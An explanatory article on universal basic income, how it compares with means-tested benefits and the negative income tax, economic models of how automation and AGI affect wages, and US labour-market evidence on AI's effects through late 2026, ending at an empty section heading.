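# Universal basic income, automation and the value of work

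## What a basic income is and why automation raises the question

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every resident or citizen, with no work requirement and no means test. In the simplest version, a surgeon, a student and someone who has not held a job in ten years all receive the same amount. Versions of the idea go back more than two centuries. The Stanford Basic Income Lab, in *What is Basic Income*, traces the American revival to around 2016 and attributes it mainly to fear that automation will push workers out of the labour market faster than ever before.

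A standard definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network, an educational charity, whose *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is periodic, which excludes one-off grants such as the lump sum that Thomas Paine proposed in 1797 for every citizen reaching adulthood. It is paid in cash, not in food, services or vouchers. It goes to individuals, so nobody's payment depends on whom they live with. It is universal. It is also unconditional, meaning that the government does not look at the recipient's income or ask whether the recipient works or wants to.

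Even a "universal" basic income always has some limit on who qualifies. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner point out in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that a residency rule might in practice exclude more people than the work-history rules of older welfare programmes.

BIEN sets no amount, but Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, count a payment as a basic income only if a person could live on it without other earnings. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend out of oil revenue, passes BIEN's five tests. Hoynes and Rothstein call it universal but too small to be a basic income, since the dividend was between $1,000 and $2,000 in the years before their paper. Their benchmark is $12,000 a year for each adult. In 2017, that would have brought a working-age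 American living alone almost to the official poverty line of $12,752. It would have put a married couple somewhat above the line for their household and left a single parent below the line for theirs.

### Guaranteed incomes, means-tested benefits and the negative income tax

A guaranteed income is also regular, unconditional cash, but it goes to a selected group, usually people below some income threshold. Most trials that newspapers describe as tests of UBI are tests of a guaranteed income. One American experiment, run by the research arm of the Silicon Valley company Y Combinator, admitted only people aged 21 to 40 whose household income was below the median for their county.

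Means-tested benefits shrink as the recipient earns more. Hoynes and Rothstein describe such programmes with a handful of numbers. The three main ones are the guarantee *G*, the benefit for a household with no earnings; the threshold *P*, the earnings at which the benefit starts to shrink; and the withdrawal rate *T*, the share of each further dollar earned that the household loses in benefit. A household with earnings *Y* above the threshold receives *G* − *T* × (*Y* − *P*), until the benefit reaches zero.

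Welfare programmes differ mostly in their guarantee, threshold and withdrawal rate. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main American cash welfare programme until 1996, had a low guarantee (about $600 a month for a family of three in the median state, in 2017 dollars), a low threshold and a withdrawal rate that was always at least 66 per cent and was 100 per cent for most of its history. It was open almost only to single parents. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which has largely replaced it for families with children, has a guarantee of zero, so people without earnings receive nothing, and the payment grows with the first dollars they earn. A UBI has a high guarantee and a withdrawal rate of zero, and it is not limited to any category of people.

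The negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman proposed in 1962, combines the benefit with the tax system. People with incomes above a break-even level pay tax on the excess, and people below it receive a fraction of their shortfall. With a break-even level of $60,000 and a rate of 20 per cent, someone with no income receives $12,000 and someone with $30,000 receives $6,000.

This looks like the opposite of a UBI, because it sends nothing to the rich. Mankiw (2019), in *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, compared it with a plan that pays everybody $12,000 a year and taxes all other income at a flat 20 per cent. Over 90 per cent of the Harvard undergraduates he asked preferred the targeted plan, mostly because they saw no reason to send money to billionaires. York, in *Illustrating How a UBI and Means-Tested Transfers Can Be Equivalent*, worked out both plans for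 four people:

| Earnings | Negative income tax: payment | Negative income tax: tax | UBI: payment | UBI: tax | Net income under either plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| $90,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $84,000 |

The last column is the same for both plans because their formulas are equivalent. Under the UBI, a person keeps 0.8*Y* and receives $12,000. Under the negative income tax, the person has *Y* plus 20 per cent of ($60,000 − *Y*), which also equals 0.8*Y* + $12,000.

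The government handles much larger sums under the UBI, though. These four people receive $48,000 under the UBI and pay back $36,000; under the negative income tax they receive $18,000 and pay $6,000. The government is $12,000 short either way (it would break even in a population whose average income was $60,000). *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* (Chang, Han and Kim, 2023) proves that, with flat taxes, a negative income tax can reproduce the net incomes of a UBI exactly, and always with a smaller gross budget. In the paper's model of an economy resembling the United States, a UBI worth a fifth of average income costs 15.4 per cent of GDP, and the equivalent negative income tax costs 3.8 per cent. No household is better or worse off under one than under the other. The gross cost of a UBI therefore leaves out part of the policy, the tax that people pay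 back.

A UBI and a negative income tax are equivalent only if the withdrawal rate equals the tax rate and both plans count the same people in the same way. A negative income tax that assesses couples jointly, for example, will not match a UBI that pays individuals. In practice, the timing also differs. Someone who loses a job in March still gets a UBI payment in April, whereas negative income tax payments can adjust only once the tax office knows about the lost income. Hoynes and Rothstein add that a payment everyone visibly receives may carry less stigma and keep more political support, even where the two plans have the same net financial effect.

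### What a payment does to hours of work

Nearly every dispute about unconditional cash is partly about whether people will work less. Two separate mechanisms affect the answer, and one worker's budget can show the difference between them. For example, the person in the table who earns $30,000 might work 1,500 hours a year at $20 an hour.

Suppose a woman who earns $30,000 a year at $20 an hour starts receiving another $12,000 a year from an outside source, such as an oil fund, and nobody's taxes change. If she keeps her hours, she has $42,000, and an extra hour still pays $20. But she could cut back to 900 hours and have the same $30,000 as before. If she values free time at all, she will probably work less. That reduction is the income effect, which is the change in how much people work because they are richer, when the reward for an extra hour stays the same.

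Suppose instead that the government taxes her earnings at 20 per cent and sends her $6,000 a year. At 1,500 hours she pays $6,000 in tax and gets $6,000 back, so she still has $30,000. But an extra hour of work now brings her $16 instead of $20, so she gives up less pay when she takes time off and has a reason to take more. This is the substitution effect, the change in how much people work because an extra hour pays more or less than before.

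The UBI in the table has both effects. It taxes her at 20 per cent and pays her $12,000, so she is $6,000 better off if she works the same hours, and she keeps $16 from each extra hour. Both effects push her towards working less. The negative income tax has the same effects even though she gets no tax bill, because she loses 20 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns.

Hoynes and Rothstein describe a UBI, leaving aside how it is funded, as a pure income effect. Funding it through taxes on earnings adds a substitution effect, which also applies to people who gain nothing from the payment. The person on $60,000 in the table ends the year with the same income as before but keeps only 80 cents of each extra dollar she earns.

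When a UBI replaces an existing benefit, the substitution effect can also encourage work. If the same $20-an-hour worker were out of work and received $12,000 a year from a programme that withdraws a dollar for each dollar earned, her first 600 hours of work would leave her no better off. If the UBI in the table replaced that programme, she would keep $16 from each of those hours. Some supporters want a UBI for this reason, as a way out of what they call the welfare trap. Hoynes and Rothstein doubt that the trap is still common in the United States, where the Earned Income Tax Credit has made the combined withdrawal rate negative at low incomes and few people now receive cash welfare.

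Economists therefore agree on the direction of the income effect and argue about its size. Researchers designed a negative income tax trial in New Jersey to measure the strength of both effects, according to Econlib's *Negative Income Tax*, and trials of cash payments have been measuring them ever since. Whether a fall in hours would be bad depends on the purpose of the payment, so two supporters of a UBI could judge the same trial result differently. Someone who wants a UBI to end welfare traps wants people to work more, while someone who wants it because machines have taken the decent jobs may be content, as Hoynes and Rothstein note, if people use the money to turn down the bad ones.

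### The labour share

What a country produces in a year becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part that goes to people for their work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at 53.0 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The highest was 66.2 per cent, at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

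"Compensation" includes employers' contributions to benefits as well as wages, and it covers everyone from the cleaner to the chief executive, so the labour share does not show how pay is divided among workers. Self-employed people's income is hard to classify, because a plumber who owns a van earns partly from labour and partly from the van. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Its figure also leaves out government, charities and households. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which uses estimates from the International Labour Organization, covers the whole economy, so the two series should not be compared.

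Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American workers' hourly compensation rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, so workers earned more but received a smaller share of the total. Pay falls if the drop in the labour share outweighs the growth in output. For example, workers might receive 53 of the 100 an economy produces before machines raise its output to 150. They would then receive 60 if the labour share dropped to 40 per cent, but only 45 if it dropped to 30 per cent.

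That second outcome would be easier to bear if most people had another way to get a share of what the economy produces. People broadly get a share by working, by owning things that earn an income, or by receiving money from the state. Ownership is more concentrated than income. Chang and colleagues cite survey figures for the United States that put the Gini coefficient at 0.63 for income and 0.78 for wealth, where zero means everyone has the same amount and one means a single person has everything.

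State support goes mostly to people whom nobody expects to work. Using American data for 2016, and leaving out health insurance, Hoynes and Rothstein found that households with an elderly member received an average of $12,600 per person, adjusted for household size. Households with no children and no elderly or disabled members received $500. Even households without children that had no earnings received only about $2,000 on average. A healthy adult of working age therefore relies almost entirely on wages for income, and a UBI would add a second source that does not depend on anyone wanting to buy that person's labour.

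### Two questions about replacing work

Whether cash can replace the income from work depends on what automation does to wages, how people behave when they receive the money, and whether a government can raise enough of it from those who own the machines. Much of this can be calculated, but the inputs are uncertain.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides income, a job gives people time structure, social contact, status, activity and a shared purpose, which she called its latent benefits. Kasy and Lehner accept that a UBI can provide safety and a sense of autonomy as well as cash, but they doubt that it provides meaning, social inclusion, status or a structure for the day. They would add a job guarantee, a public promise of paid work to anyone in a defined group who wants it. They think the guarantee would help some people much more than others, because someone who has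 been unemployed for years may need the job more than the money, while someone whose life is already full may benefit more from the security of a monthly payment.

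## How automation can lower wages, and when it does not

The economist David Ricardo first expected machinery to benefit everyone by making goods cheaper, but around 1820 he came to fear that it would leave workers unemployed. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told this story to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a warning against confident forecasts. Imas said that machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but people spent the money they saved on other things, especially services, and that spending created new jobs.

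For a long time, economists' standard models largely ruled out what Ricardo feared. They described technology as something that makes workers or machines more productive at everything they do. In such a model, better machines raise every group's wages, as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo point out in *Tasks at work* (2025). Their own model divides production into tasks and allows wages to rise or fall.

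### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Making and selling a smartphone involves design, assembly, stock control, advertising, delivery and many other tasks. In the task model, firms give each task to the group of workers or the machine that can do it most cheaply. Automation happens when machines become able to do a task more cheaply than the people who used to do it.

Automating a task pushes wages in two directions. The workers who did the task must compete for the tasks that remain, which lowers their pay. This is called the displacement effect. But automation also makes the product cheaper to produce, so output grows and firms need more of every other task, including those that people still do. This is called the productivity effect, and it raises wages.

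For a small change, and for a group of workers who don't compete with other groups for tasks, Acemoglu and colleagues combine the two effects in one equation:

percentage change in wage = (1/λ) × (percentage growth in output − percentage of the group's tasks lost)

Here λ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and they assume it is below 1. If λ is 0.5, a group that loses 4 per cent of its tasks while output grows by 3 per cent takes a 2 per cent pay cut.

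How much automation raises output depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. A machine that does a job for 95 per cent of the worker's cost displaces as many people as one that does it for 5 per cent, and the labour share falls in both cases, but the more expensive machine saves very little. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation that saves so little "so-so", and it is the kind most likely to reduce pay.

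Technology also creates new tasks. Radiography created the occupation of radiology, and smartphones with GPS made ride-hailing jobs possible. When people do the new tasks, wages and the labour share rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

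### A worked example

Suppose a small economy makes only furniture, which takes three tasks: cutting, assembly and finishing. Machines do the cutting, and a thousand workers divide themselves equally between assembly and finishing. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that output is proportional to the cube root of the quantities of the three tasks multiplied together, so a third of the income goes to each task. The economy makes $150,000 worth of furniture a day. Workers do two of the three tasks, so they receive $100,000 a day, or $100 each.

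Now firms install robots that can do as much assembly as 6,750 workers, and all the assemblers move to finishing. Finishing doubles and assembly rises 13.5-fold, so the product of the three quantities rises 27-fold and output triples. Workers now get only a third of the income, but a third of $450,000 is $150,000, or $150 each.

If the robots can do only as much assembly as 1,458 workers, with everything else unchanged, output rises to $270,000, 1.8 times its level before automation. The workers receive a third of that, so their wage falls from $100 to $90. Firms still prefer the robots because a unit of assembly costs about $62 from a robot and $90 from a person. Since the workers lost half their tasks, output would have to double to keep their wage at $100, which would require robots equal to 2,000 assemblers.

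| | Output per day | Labour share | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | $150,000 | 67% | $100 |
| Robots equal to 6,750 assemblers | $450,000 | 33% | $150 |
| Robots equal to 1,458 assemblers | $270,000 | 33% | $90 |
| Robots equal to 1,458 assemblers, plus more cutting machines | $362,000 | 33% | $121 |

The last row shows that the effect on wages depends heavily on the supply of other machines. The wage fell to $90 because the number of cutting machines was fixed, which left too little cut wood for the extra finishers and robots. If firms could rent more cutting machines at the old price, they would expand cutting in line with output, and the same mediocre robots would raise the wage to $121.

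Acemoglu and colleagues prove this more generally. Automation always raises the average wage if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, markets are competitive, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Some workers can still suffer large losses while the average rises. In the furniture economy, every assembler could become a finisher overnight. If assemblers had no other skill, they would bear the whole displacement effect while finishers gained from the productivity effect.

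American data suggest that the losses from automation have been uneven. Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. In a group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and hours per person fell by 8.2 per cent. In a group that gained 10 per cent more new tasks, relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and hours rose by 26 per cent. Because these figures compare groups, they leave out any gain that automation brought to everyone, and they cannot show by themselves whether the groups that lost tasks became poorer in absolute terms.

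Helping workers with their existing tasks can also lower their pay, although people often describe it as the harmless alternative to automation. A better hammer lets a carpenter do more in an hour, but if customers do not want much more carpentry, the price of carpentry falls and most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

The task model mostly measures how much work a group loses. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that it also matters which parts of a job machines take over. Most jobs combine tasks that need training with tasks that almost anyone could do. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can earn more. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment in the occupation can grow while pay falls.

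Their main example compares bookkeeping clerks with warehouse clerks who keep track of stock. Computers took over routine work in both jobs. In bookkeeping, this was mostly the simple work, such as copying and adding up figures, so clerks were left with the problems that needed judgement. Their pay rose and their number fell. In warehouses, record-keeping had been the skilled part of the job, and computers left clerks with more of the lifting and fetching. Their pay fell and their number grew.

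Autor and Thompson tested whether the pattern was general by measuring expertise from the wording of official job descriptions, treating rare, specialised vocabulary as a sign that a task needs more knowledge. Across four decades of American data, wages rose and employment fell in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened in occupations that lost expert ones. An occupation can therefore seem to be doing well by its pay and badly by its employment, or the other way round. Higher pay for bookkeepers does little to help a former clerk who could add up the figures but could not do the work that replaced that task.

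### When machines can do every task

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers keeps some tasks that no other workers or machines can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. This includes physical work, for which he counts robots and energy as part of the cost of computing. He also assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, an assumption that matters a great deal for services that people may want from other people.

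Under these assumptions, the cost of computing puts a ceiling on wages. If $30 buys the computing needed for an hour of an accountant's work, no client will pay a human accountant more than $30 for the same result. The wage stays above zero because an hour of human accounting frees $30 worth of computing for other uses. In Restrepo's notation, the ceiling is *A* × *α*, where *α* is the amount of computing that replaces a unit of the person's work and *A* is what a unit of computing can produce elsewhere.

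Better algorithms therefore do not necessarily lower the ceiling. If they halved the computing needed for every kind of work, *α* would halve, but each unit of computing would produce twice as much, so *A* would double. People lose if their work comes to need little computing to replicate compared with other work.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not have to. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, so AI eventually does them. Hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary, and firms may leave them to people permanently. But these jobs do not offer rising wages, because if a potter's pay rose above the cost of the computing needed to replace them, someone would automate pottery.

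Wages then stop growing while the economy continues to expand, and the labour share approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers might one day reach 10⁵⁴. At the upper estimate, 8 billion brains would together perform less than 10²⁸.

Restrepo proves that in this model, total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it, even though labour's share of income falls close to zero. Suppose a tenth of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to. They would produce a tenth of the old output and could pay themselves their old wages. If such a move raised total output, a competitive economy would already have made it. So these workers must produce, and earn, at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

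The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the AI economy for that land and may no longer be able to afford the old wages. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The guarantee also covers only total wages, so some people can lose heavily while others gain.

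Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a more pessimistic result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simplest ones first. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks that people can do, and automation advances slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They model scenarios in which machines take twenty years or five years to reach that limit. Wages can start to fall well before then if automation outpaces capital accumulation, for the same reason that wages fell in the furniture economy when it had too few cutting machines.

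The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they compare wages after automation with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing, where people produce everything with their skills. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers already have capital that cannot operate without them, and their wages include a scarcity premium. They lose that premium once capital can operate without them. Workers in Restrepo's model also lose such a premium when AI takes over the last task that people with their skill could do, and their wage drops at once to the cost of the computing that can replicate their work. His theorem guarantees that total wages will be higher than in a world without computing, but they can still fall sharply from their level just before full automation.

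The path there depends on whether computing power or better algorithms are in short supply. If AI can do a job but computing is scarce, Restrepo finds that automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but progress is limited by algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Pay can then fall suddenly for some workers, while others, whose work AI cannot yet do, earn a temporary premium.

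All of this depends on AI being able to replace people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also models a future in which AI remains a tool that needs a human user. As AI becomes abundant in that scenario, its share of income shrinks towards zero, and people keep a stable share because the amount of work they can do limits production. If AI can do every essential task without help, the scarce inputs are computing hardware and robots, and almost all income goes to whoever owns them.

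### The "messy middle"

Before machines can do everything, AI could take many people's jobs without creating enough wealth to compensate them. The policy researcher Molly Kinder calls this period the "messy middle".

For example, suppose AI replaces a million American workers who earn $100,000 each. If the AI costs 90 per cent as much as the workers did, employers save $10 billion a year, or $10,000 per displaced worker. A government that taxed the whole saving and divided it among 340 million residents could pay each of them about $30 a year. If the AI costs only 10 per cent as much, employers save $90 billion. That would replace 90 per cent of the displaced workers' pay if it all went to them, but divided among all residents it would provide a basic income of only about $265 a year.

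Targeting the money would therefore help a great deal, but Patel doubts that a government could do it. Officials would not know which layoffs AI had caused. Voters on ordinary wages might also refuse to pay a former Meta employee $200,000 a year to match an old salary.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, told Patel that the messy middle is possible, but only under narrow conditions. AI would have to be good enough to replace people on a scale that creates a new political problem, yet only "a hair" cheaper than they are. He thinks AI that capable would more likely make the economy grow very fast, leaving plenty to redistribute. Even without redistribution, he expects either high interest rates or rapidly falling prices for everything machines make, so small savings would soon buy a lot. Patel added that an AI able to replace software engineers entirely could probably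 replace accountants and analysts too, which would make the gains even larger.

The point about savings doesn't apply to people who have none. Trammell thinks the window could be wider for developing countries, whose people start with less and own little of the AI supply chain.

Imas also finds it hard to imagine mass automation with so little growth, but he worries that the losses might arrive slowly. A jump in unemployment of two or three percentage points becomes a national emergency, and the response to COVID showed that governments can then send out money quickly. If people move into worse jobs gradually, there might never be such an emergency. He gives the example of American telephone operators, whom machines replaced between about 1920 and 1940, although the technology existed from the start. Most of the operators found other work, but it paid less and often gave them fewer hours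 than they wanted.

Imas and Trammell could both be right, because Trammell mainly asks whether there would be enough money to compensate the losers, and Imas asks whether a government would be under any pressure to do it.

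## What AI had done to employment by late 2026

By the end of 2026 the United States had not had the jump in unemployment that Imas thinks would force a government to act. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) puts the November unemployment rate at 4.03 per cent, the lowest since January 2025. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job was 80.70 per cent, unchanged from October. But employers' payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its earlier counts for September and October by a combined 78,000.

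### Low unemployment with little hiring

The payroll figure comes from a survey of employers and the other two come from a survey of households, so sampling noise can make them differ for a month. The more lasting reason for the difference is that the country now needs very few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. To hold unemployment at 4 per cent, the economy has to add about 96,000 jobs in a month when the labour force grows by 100,000 people, and none when the labour force does not grow.

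Economists call this the breakeven number. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, researchers at the Dallas Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, estimated it at about 250,000 jobs a month at its peak in 2023 and about 10,000 by July 2025. Their estimate for the last five months of 2025 was slightly below zero. They attribute the drop to immigration. In the second half of 2025, about 55,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country each month than arrived. The ageing workforce also contributes. For 2026, Bank of America puts the breakeven number at 20,000 and Oxford Economics puts it at 50,000.

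In November, the household survey showed 200,000 fewer unemployed people, mainly because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Employment rose by only 22,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says unemployment fell for the wrong reason and that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Berger thinks the million is an artefact. Each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months, so comparisons across January mix two sets of estimates. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year, compared with more than a million the year before.

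People looking for work are having a harder time than the unemployment rate suggests. About 1.9 million Americans have been unemployed for at least 27 weeks. They make up 28 per cent of the unemployed, and Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab told Lichtenberg that this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. According to Berger, the share has risen because short-term unemployment has fallen and long-term unemployment has not. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) also finds that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. So the problem doesn't seem to be growing, but a year of falling unemployment has done little to help the long-term unemployed.

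None of these totals can isolate AI's effect on employment, because slow hiring could come from high interest rates, an uncertain economy or firms having hired too many people during the pandemic. AI also creates some jobs, at least while companies build its infrastructure. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

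The most widely quoted figures on AI and jobs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason they give. In May 2026 it counted 97,006 cuts, of which employers attributed 38,579 to AI. *UBI was already justified*, an article on the website of the Basic Income Earth Network, points out that AI's share of the total was 40 per cent, up from 7 per cent in January, and that the number of cuts attributed to AI was the highest for any month since the firm began tracking them in 2023. By the end of May, employers had cited AI for 87,714 cuts that year, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025.

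These counts rely on what employers say, and employers have reasons to cite AI. A chief executive who cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to tell investors that the company is adopting AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. A company might also cite AI when it lays people off to pay for data centres, even though AI has not taken over their work. Even an honest employer may not know how many of its layoffs would have happened without AI.

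The count could also be too low. A firm that stops recruiting junior staff, or leaves a post empty after someone resigns, has no job cuts to announce. If AI mostly reduces hiring, Challenger's figures will miss most of its effect. In the month of the record, American payrolls grew by 172,000, and Andy Challenger said it was "not yet the jobpocalypse some predicted".

### Fewer young people hired

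The strongest evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or speed up. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other occupations, after adjusting for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

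Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms and sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure, mainly using scores from the language model GPT-4. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The most exposed groups therefore employed 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent fewer in July 2025.

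A change of this size barely affects the totals, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job displacement.

Young workers in exposed jobs are mostly keeping them. Since 2022, the rate at which they leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much as it has in less exposed occupations. The gap comes from hiring. Economists at the Dallas Fed similarly found that the main change is a fall in the number of young people moving straight into an exposed job from outside the workforce, for example from university. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), which draws on data about what people actually do with the company's model Claude, reports no systematic rise in unemployment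 in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, but suggestive evidence that these occupations have hired fewer workers aged 22 to 25.

Is AI the cause? Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures are descriptive and do not settle this. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply from 2022, and many exposed occupations are also ones in which people can work from home or usually need a degree, so something else about these jobs might explain the slump. They tested this by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one rival explanation at a time and then for three together:

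| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25, percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains a little. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. If employers want fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment is correct and the unadjusted gap exaggerates AI's effect. But if AI is good at precisely what people learn from textbooks and lectures, its effect should be largest in graduate jobs, and the adjustment removes part of that effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree,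 which is hard to explain only by a fall in demand for graduates.

The timing casts doubt on ChatGPT as the explanation. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records and found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The ADP data also show exposed and unexposed occupations diverging before then, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to the others by November 2022, so the later decline is not just a return to normal. They add that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

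Their best evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned towards Claude doing the task. The association weakens steadily with age. In occupations where people mostly use Claude as a helper, employment of young workers shows no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster than elsewhere. A rise in interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces the documented, checkable knowledge that new graduates bring and complements what people learn on the job, but it is still only a correlation across occupations.

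### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise without extra layoffs if people take longer to find new jobs. If 100,000 people lose or leave their jobs each month and take two months to find new ones, 200,000 are unemployed at any time. If they take three months, the number rises to 300,000.

According to Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Cleveland Fed, November 2026), unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. Kaymak also finds that people in these occupations are not losing or leaving jobs at a faster rate, but are taking longer to find new ones.

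Two reports from the Richmond Fed suggest that AI can account for only part of the national slowdown. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, found that the chance of finding a job has fallen most for people with stable employment histories, and more in occupations highly exposed to AI. But too few people fit both descriptions to drive the national figure. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

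Young workers may not be the only ones affected. Goldman Sachs found that AI layoffs were hitting workers aged 35 and over hardest, with job searches about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). In California, Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The state's employment department now helps run a public dashboard, the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), which tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Unlike Challenger's figures, these claims record people who are actually out of work.

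However, unemployment statistics by occupation leave out graduates who have never had a job, because the national household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Fairlie and Wu avoided this problem by looking at all recent graduates together. They counted people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and were no longer studying. They compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

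Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates, or to people of the same age without degrees. They also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including this group raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

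That result can be partly reconciled with the payroll evidence, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café still counts as employed. In the ADP data, young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew enough to offset most of the fall in exposed ones, leaving their total employment only 1.9 per cent lower than in November 2022. Employment in every older age group had grown, however, by as much as 11 per cent among 35-to-40-year-olds. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the four previous summers, which is a good test for a sudden shock in 2026 but a weaker one for an effect that had been building since 2023.

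Their finding counts against the more dramatic forecasts. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years, even without a recession.

### Why the studies disagree

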